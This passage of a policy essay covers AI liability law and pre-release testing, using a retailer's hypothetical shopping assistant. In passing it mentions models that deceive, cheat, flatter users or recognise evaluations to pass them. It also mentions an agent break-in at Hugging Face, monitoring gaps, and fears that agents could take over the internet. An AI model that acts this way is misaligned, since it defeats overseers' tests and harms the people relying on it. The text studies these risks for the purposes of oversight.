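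Scannell's reading follows the definition closely, but it leaves the word "development" in Article 55 with little purpose. One way to reconcile the definition with that word is to hold developers responsible, once a model is on the market, for risks that arose while they were building it. The Act would then not cover a model that never reaches the market, however much damage it did in testing.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, notes an exception for models that a company builds into its own systems for purely internal work, but this exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A developer whose staff already use such a model at work may therefore have put it on the market without selling it to anyone. It's unclear whether running a test counts as this kind of use.

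Under the Commission's position, a company would be liable for failing to contain its model, not for whatever its tests reveal. One practical advantage is that the company can reduce this liability by securing its test environment, without running fewer tests.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Customers injured by an AI system can claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), but not under the AI Act, which regulates companies. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover a breach of privacy on its own, so a customer whose address the assistant leaked would have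 to claim under another law.

Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew. A developer could not rely on the defence if a published method would have revealed the problem, even if it had not read the paper.

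A behaviour counts as "unknowable before deployment" if finding it would cost too much, but the defence depends on whether anybody *could* have discovered the defect. The defence might therefore fail for a company that skipped a feasible test costing $1 billion, although courts have not settled how far cost matters.

A developer is also unlikely to be excused because its system fails at random. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English court heard claims from patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify which bags. The judge rejected the defence because the risk itself was known. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its assistant sometimes gives dangerous instructions can't rely on the fact that nobody could predict which conversation would produce them. Later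 English judges have criticised other parts of the decision, and it doesn't bind courts in the EU.

EU countries may also keep or introduce rules that exclude the defence, subject to conditions. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the previous directive, so the same undiscoverable defect could lead to compensation in one country and not in another.

### "Known or knowable" in the United States

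American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. California's leading case on warnings is *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), in which a shipyard electrician sued the makers of asbestos products over lung disease. The state's Supreme Court let the makers argue that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold the products. It held that a manufacturer is strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk only if the risk was known, or could have been known from the best generally recognised scientific knowledge of the time.

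This is still stricter than negligence, the ordinary rule that people must take reasonable care. A careful company might know of a one-in-a-million failure and reasonably decide not to warn about it. That could be a good defence to a negligence claim, but under *Anderson* a jury could still find that the missing warning was a defect.

Negligence takes the cost of precautions into account, which makes it the closest of these rules to "knowable with effort". In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote the idea as a formula. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

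B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Hand had also ruled in 1932 that tugboat owners could be at fault for not carrying radios even though few others carried them. A developer can't be sure of escaping liability just because none of its competitors ran a test.

Bengio and colleagues note that most management of AI risks is voluntary, but a few jurisdictions are turning some practices into law. California did so with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish how they assess catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also report on risks from using their models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage,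 in a single incident of certain kinds. The state can fine developers that break these rules, but the law doesn't set up compensation for people hurt by a model.

Bot Mutiny reports that a nonprofit has sued OpenAI in a Californian court over the Hugging Face break-in, under the state's computer-crime law, and that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The law concerns people who *knowingly* access computers without permission, so the court may have to decide what a company knows when its agents act while none of its staff are watching.

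### A parcel on the stairs

Suppose the retailer's assistant, which can change deliveries, starts telling couriers to leave heavy parcels on shared staircases. This settles complaints about missed deliveries, and nobody at the company had thought to test for it. A neighbour trips over a boxed wardrobe and breaks an arm.

In one version of the story, the assistant does this in 1 of every 2,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations would have included about five examples, with a 99% chance of at least one. Running the conversations would cost $100, at a cent each, and paying people to read them might cost $20,000. With 10 million conversations a month, the assistant sends 5,000 such instructions. If 1 in 5,000 hurts somebody, at an average loss of $50,000, the expected loss is $50,000 a month. The test would have cost less than one month's expected loss, so the retailer was negligent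 by Hand's formula.

Courts usually ask whether a company could foresee the general kind of harm, not exactly how it came about. This weakens an argument the retailer might make, that it could not have calculated P for a harm it had never thought of. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A lamp fell in, and an unexpected explosion burned a boy. The boy won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even if an explosion wasn't. Somebody tripping over a badly placed parcel is similarly easy to foresee, so a behaviour missing from the company's list may still lead to a foreseeable harm.

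In the other version, the assistant sends these instructions only when it deals with a shopping agent that another company releases three months after the launch, so no test before release could have included that agent.

| Rule | A test would have found it | No test before release could have |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Liable if the test was worth its cost | Probably not liable, unless careless after release |
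| EU product liability | Retailer liable, and the developer too if its model was defective | Not liable if the development-risk defence succeeds |
| California's duty to warn | Developer liable if the risk was knowable from generally recognised science and it gave no warning | Developer not liable |
| SB 53 | No catastrophic risk: the harm is too small | The same |

Under the EU directive, the retailer would probably count as a manufacturer because it developed the assistant for its own use. The model's developer might reply that the retailer's instructions caused the problem, a defence available to makers of components.

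The second version is harder for the retailer than the table suggests. Under the directive, what could be discovered while the manufacturer still controls the product also counts, and the retailer controls its assistant every day. The defence may work if the neighbour falls on the shopping agent's first day, but six weeks later the retailer could have found the problem in its own records. A court might also ask whether the real defect was that the assistant would write almost anything to a courier when asked, which testers could have discovered without the new agent.

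### Rewards for not looking

Critics of foreseeability rules worry that they reward companies for staying ignorant. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system has a hidden fault that will do $1 million of damage. A test costing $20,000 would certainly find it, and fixing it would cost $100,000. Looking then costs the company $20,000 + 10% × $100,000 = $30,000 on average. The cost of not looking depends on how likely a court is to make the company pay for a fault it hadn't found:

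| Chance of having to pay if the fault causes harm | Average cost of not looking |
|---|---|
| 0% (liable only for what it actually knew) | $0 |
| 20% (liable for what it could have known, but this is hard to prove) | $20,000 |
| 50% (the same, but easier to prove) | $50,000 |
| 100% (strict liability with no defence) | $100,000 |

A company that cares only about money will run the test if the chance is above 30%. Rules based on what a company could have known can therefore work, but only if injured people can prove what a test would have found. If the company never ran the test, it has no results to give them as evidence.

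The problem is worse when only a few companies can do the research. Any doctor with enough patients could add to scientific knowledge about asbestos, but much research on an AI model requires access to its weights. If the developers don't look for faults, the state of the art may not advance, and a fault may remain "unknowable" partly because they chose not to look.

Under strict liability without a defence, a company gains nothing by staying ignorant of faults, but it must also pay for faults that no test could have found. In the example, it would pay $100,000 on average for such a fault, and testing could not reduce that amount. Supporters of strict liability can answer that the neighbour on the stairs was even less able to foresee the accident, and that the retailer could have prevented it by not letting the assistant write to couriers, even without foreseeing anything. Opponents can reply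 that companies might withdraw useful products along with dangerous ones.

The EU directive falls between these positions because the manufacturer has to prove the defence. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. A developer that never looked for a fault will find it hard to prove that nobody could have found it. Under *Anderson*, by contrast, the injured person has to show that the risk was known or knowable, so the developer wins if the evidence is missing.

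## Matching testing requirements and other rules to what can be known

Liability makes a company pay after its system has hurt somebody. Governments can also set rules that apply before release, but such a rule works only if companies can find out what it asks of them. The three categories therefore call for different rules:

| Category | What a rule can require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Disclosure, or a fixed standard | The developer tells the retailer how often forged receipts fool its model |
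| Knowable with effort | A test, with the accuracy, budget, access and burden of proof stated | The retailer shows that its assistant leaks an address in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations |
| Unknowable before deployment | Limits on exposure, or no release | The assistant starts with a tenth of customers and small refunds |

Disclosing a known behaviour takes very little extra work because somebody has already done the testing. Fixed standards suit behaviours that companies can measure accurately. If measurements are often off by a factor of 1.5, as OpenAI's forecasts were, one system could easily pass while an equally safe one fails.

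For behaviours that are knowable with effort, a rule that only tells companies to test achieves little. Suppose a rule requires a leak rate below 1 in 100,000, and the retailer has run 10,000 conversations without a leak. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the limit. The retailer can't launch if it has the burden of proof, but it can if the regulator has to prove that the assistant breaks the rule, because 10,000 clean conversations are no evidence of danger. Meeting the standard would take 300,000 clean conversations, which would cost $3,000 at a cent each, so it is reasonable to put the burden on the retailer.

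A rule should also specify what testers may access. In Anthropic's auditing experiment, only the teams with access to the model's weights and training data found its hidden aim. If a rule doesn't specify access, outside auditors could satisfy it by testing the model only through a chat window, and find very little.

When a behaviour can't be known before deployment, it helps to ask how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could undo it. A retailer can absorb the loss from a new refund scam, for example, but can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, recommend a quick response to frequent, fast harms and long-term monitoring of harms that build up slowly. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds set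 in advance, and a way for people to take over or shut the system down.

### What a test is worth

A test is worth the improvement it makes to a decision. Suppose that releasing a system gains 10 (in millions of dollars, say) if it is safe and loses 200 if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 4%. Not releasing it is worth 0. Releasing it untested is worth, on average:

0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 1.6

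Now suppose a test catches 70% of dangerous systems and never raises a false alarm. If the company releases only a system that passes, the chance of releasing a dangerous one falls from 4% to 1.2%:

0.96 × 10 − 0.012 × 200 = 7.2

The test adds 5.6, so it is worth running if its price and the losses from delay total less than that. A perfect test would add 8. A test that catches no dangerous systems adds nothing, even if it looks thorough. False alarms also reduce a test's value. If this test wrongly rejected a tenth of safe systems, it would add about 4.6.

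The size of the possible loss matters too:

| Loss if the system is dangerous | Release untested | Release only if it passes the 70% test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.6 | 7.2 | Test, then release if it passes |
| 400 | −6.4 | 4.8 | Test, then release if it passes |
| 2,000 | −70.4 | −14.4 | Don't release |

In the last row, the test works as well as before but is worthless, because the company should hold the system back whether it passes or fails. A test would have to catch more than 88% of dangerous systems to make release worthwhile.

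The 4% is the most doubtful number, because nobody can measure the chance that a new system has a dangerous fault of a kind nobody has listed. If the chance is 5%, releasing the system untested loses 0.5 on average, so a small disagreement about the chance can reverse the decision to release without testing. The decision to test is less sensitive to the chance. With a loss of 200, the test adds 2.8 if the chance of danger is 2%, and 6.5 if it is 5%.

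### Releasing to a few people first

A company can also learn by releasing the system to a tenth of its users and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. If the harm is proportional to the number of users and always shows itself at this stage, a dangerous system costs 20 instead of 200:

0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 20 = 8.8

This is better than the 7.2 from testing, before counting the cost of making the other users wait. But the advantage disappears if the harm doesn't show. Let q be the chance that a dangerous system reveals itself in the first stage. If it doesn't, the company releases it to everybody and loses the other 180 as well:

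value = 9.6 − 0.04 × [20 + (1 − q) × 180]

| How the harm behaves | Value of staged release |
|---|---|
| It always shows in the first stage | 8.8 |
| It shows half the time | 5.2 |
| It never shows in the first stage | 1.6 |
| One sudden event does all the damage | 1.6 |

The last row covers a system that would, for example, help a single user start an epidemic. If that user is in the first tenth of users, the whole loss of 200 comes at once, before the company can withdraw the system. If not, the first stage goes well, the company releases the system to everybody, and the loss comes then, so staging has only delayed it.

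A company can use both methods by testing a system and, if it passes, releasing it in stages. If harm always shows in the first stage, the combination is worth 9.36, so the test adds only 0.56 to staged release. If harm is sudden or hidden, the test adds the full 5.6. Governments that can't require every test should therefore prioritise tests for sudden and irreversible dangers.

Real first stages often do a poor job of revealing harm. The users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for example, seemed to like it. A first stage can also be too small. A tenth of the retailer's customers have only a million conversations a month, which is too few to reveal very rare failures. The first customers may also be unrepresentative, because a fraudster with a good trick has a reason to save it for the full launch.

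### Monitoring, withdrawal and insurance

Staged release depends on somebody noticing the harm, but monitoring can fail without anybody realising. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had for eleven months overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. It then raised its past estimate of one of the risks from chemical and biological weapons. A rule that requires monitoring should therefore also require companies to check that the monitoring works, for instance by planting fake violations and counting how many the monitors catch.

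Companies also need to hear about failures elsewhere. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. In the other countries, a retailer might learn about a new scam only by falling victim to it.

A company can easily keep the power to withdraw a system that runs on its own servers. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so any staged trial of an open-weight model has to come before publication.

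Insurance spreads the cost of harms that nobody prevented, and can also reward testing. In the example, an insurer that set premiums equal to the expected loss would charge 8 to cover an untested system. If the system has passed the 70% test, the chance that it is dangerous is 0.012/0.972, or about 1.2%, and the premium falls to about 2.5. This gives the company a reason to test even if it cares only about its premium.

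Strict liability gives a company less incentive to test if the company is too small to pay for the whole loss. Suppose a loss of 50 would bankrupt it. Its own expected loss from an untested release is then only 0.04 × 50 = 2, so the release is worth 7.6 to the company, but only 1.6 once the victims' losses are counted. The test is worth only 1.4 to the company, instead of 5.6. Compulsory insurance that covers the whole loss would correct this.

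However, insurers have the same gaps in their knowledge as everyone else. They can use records to price the risk that an AI system will give forbidden refunds, but they have no records of a failure that has never happened. Thousands of businesses may also rely on one model, so a single fault could lead them all to claim at once.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why it is a problem for governments not to know a technology's effects before release. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, so it is hard to change.

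CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people to discover some of what it can do. Once people are using a model, it can be hard to withdraw. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT as it launched GPT-5. Many users had become attached to the old model, and after they complained, OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

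Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. The retailer, for example, might keep enough trained staff for six months so that they could take over from the assistant if necessary. Otherwise, it might have to keep a faulty assistant running because nobody else could answer customers.

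The dilemma is less severe than it first appears. Some harms can be foreseen early, such as players steering AI Dungeon towards sexual stories. Late control can also work, though often slowly and at great expense, as it did with leaded petrol. Staged release lets people see some of the effects while the system is still easy to withdraw, but it doesn't help with harm that is sudden or takes years to appear.

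### Thresholds and safety cases

Supporters of testing want developers to decide in advance which results would matter. A company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards or a delayed release if a model has it. Some also want the developer to bear the burden of proof by making a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

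Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much of this form. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight claims, including that:

- the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide;
- the expected harm from known misalignment is low;
- severe misalignment that is unknown and affects all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely;
- the company's safeguards would probably stop catastrophic harm from most of the rest;
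- the company has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.

This form lets critics attack a particular claim. The third claim, for example, rests on four lines of evidence, each of which makes unknown misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they could fail independently. If one model fooled several kinds of test in the same way, it would be a mistake to count each test as separate evidence. Anthropic's list of the report's limitations includes the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

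In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart say that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability. They say that evaluations can also, with enough effort, assess some risks of misuse, because testers can try the same things as criminals. But Barnett and Thiergart argue that current methods can't set an upper limit on what a model can do, reliably forecast the abilities of future models, or robustly assess the risks from AI systems that act on their own. They conclude that evaluations are valuable but shouldn't be the main way of ensuring safety.

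The objection to forecasts needs some qualifying because developers have predicted pre-training loss and some benchmark scores fairly well. Barnett and Thiergart's point about autonomous systems has held up better, as Apollo Research's inconclusive tests of GPT-6 Astra showed.

### Resilience

Some researchers would focus less on the model and more on the society that uses it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will be transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which limits how much making one company's model safe can achieve. They favour many kinds of defence, with alignment as only one of them, and call resilience "the most neglected component today".

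Resilience means being able to absorb harm and recover from it. The retailer could cap the refunds its assistant can pay in a day, let customers appeal to a person, and keep backups of its records. These precautions would limit the damage from a scam nobody has invented yet, so they suit behaviour that cannot be known before deployment.

The researchers' view that people and organisations change slowly is hard to combine with their view that AI's abilities improve quickly, because defences that depend on organisations could then arrive late. They can reply that slow organisations also delay many of AI's effects, since a hospital or a bank takes years to adopt a new tool. This reply is weaker for criminals, who don't need an institution's approval to use one. Resilience also can't help much when recovery from a harm is impossible.

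### Slowing down so that testing can catch up

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He gives two reasons:

1. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has advanced much faster, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.
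2. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and act on their own, so researchers could use an extra year or two to learn how to prevent such behaviour.

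In the value-of-information example, suppose a delay lets researchers improve the test from catching 70% of dangerous systems to catching 90%. The plan's value rises from 7.2 to 8.8, so the delay is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than 1.6. If researchers learn nothing in the meantime, the delay adds no value through better testing. Amodei's case therefore depends on how much alignment research can achieve in a year or two, which nobody has shown.

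Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading company would admit outside evaluators, democratic countries and their companies would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace of development. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

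Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, finds this inadequate. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate such an agreement.

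Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide useful time, but they criticise people who treat it as the main way to keep society safe. Amodei also has an interest in the outcome, since industry-wide limits could protect a leading company from competitors. This doesn't refute his argument, but it is a reason to examine the details of his proposals. Some of them, such as admitting outside evaluators, constrain Anthropic as well.

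### Not building what nobody can predict

Yampolskiy goes further than any of them. In his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) and elsewhere, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can fully predict, explain or control a system more intelligent than people.
2. Such a system could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers.
3. Those who want to build it should have to prove that they can control it.
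4. No such proof exists, and he believes that none is possible.
5. So nobody should build it. People can get many of AI's benefits from narrower systems.

The argument depends less on the first premise than it seems to, and more on the second premise and the burden of proof in the third. People can't predict every move of a chess program, but nobody wants to ban chess programs, because losing to one is harmless. In the example with a loss of 2,000, which has the same structure, the company should hold the system back even though its test catches most dangerous systems.

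An opponent can therefore accept that superintelligence would be unpredictable and still reject the conclusion. They might think a catastrophe is much less likely than 4%, or that limits on what the system can do would contain it. They might also deny that holding back is worth 0, because people would go on dying of diseases the system could have cured. Yampolskiy can answer that humanity could still get the benefits later if it waits, but not if it goes extinct.

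### How outside checks work now

All of these positions depend on someone checking what developers say about their own systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026, and its reviews show how much a careful outsider can establish.

In February, Anthropic reported that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) replied in May that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. In its 186-page August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

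Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion of that rating in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

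A conclusion that rests on a model's limited capability may not apply to the next model. METR's reviewers would need other evidence to reach the same conclusion about a more capable model.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR had more access for its next assessment. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

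Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers at least know that the evidence exists.

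Both leading American companies now let outside assessors work on their premises. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports. It can require them to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

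The comparison with banks is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic invited METR voluntarily. Amodei wants legislation to require such evaluators.

OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models) as the four assessors. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control, both in training and in use inside the company. Apollo may also explain publicly how its access was limited.

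OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

Access during development matters because a test of the finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident happened long before outside testing usually takes place. Some of the worst risks may come from a company's own use of an unreleased model, and many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. An assessor who receives only the finished model can't examine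 that internal use or the company's monitoring and procedures.

### When the label is wrong

The main objection to sorting behaviours into categories is that people will misuse the labels. A developer can call a behaviour "unknowable" to avoid paying for a test. In the example with a loss of 200, a company that believes the label will release the system untested and give up the 5.6 that the test would have added.

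A useless test can be worse than no test if people trust it. Suppose the loss is 400 and the company believes that its test catches 70% of dangerous systems, when in fact the systems recognise the test and it catches none. The company expects to gain 4.8 by releasing a system that passes, when it should expect to lose 6.4. Without the test, it would not have released the system.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting that doctors suspected an infection.

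Rules can make the labels "unknowable" and "tested" harder to abuse. A developer that calls a behaviour unknowable could have to publish what it tried, what it spent and what stopped it. The claim could lapse after a year, since a new method may have made the behaviour knowable by then. A developer that calls a system tested could have to report how many deliberately planted faults its testers found. That figure may overstate how many natural faults the test would find, because planted faults can be easier to find, but it is better than an assumed detection rate of 70%.

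As a simpler safeguard, the UK's AI Security Institute will not designate any AI system as "safe", according to CFG, because evaluations alone can't establish that. The retailer could be equally careful in describing its assistant. Its managers would learn much more from "no leaks in 300,000 simulated conversations, none of them with a determined fraudster" than from "tested for privacy".
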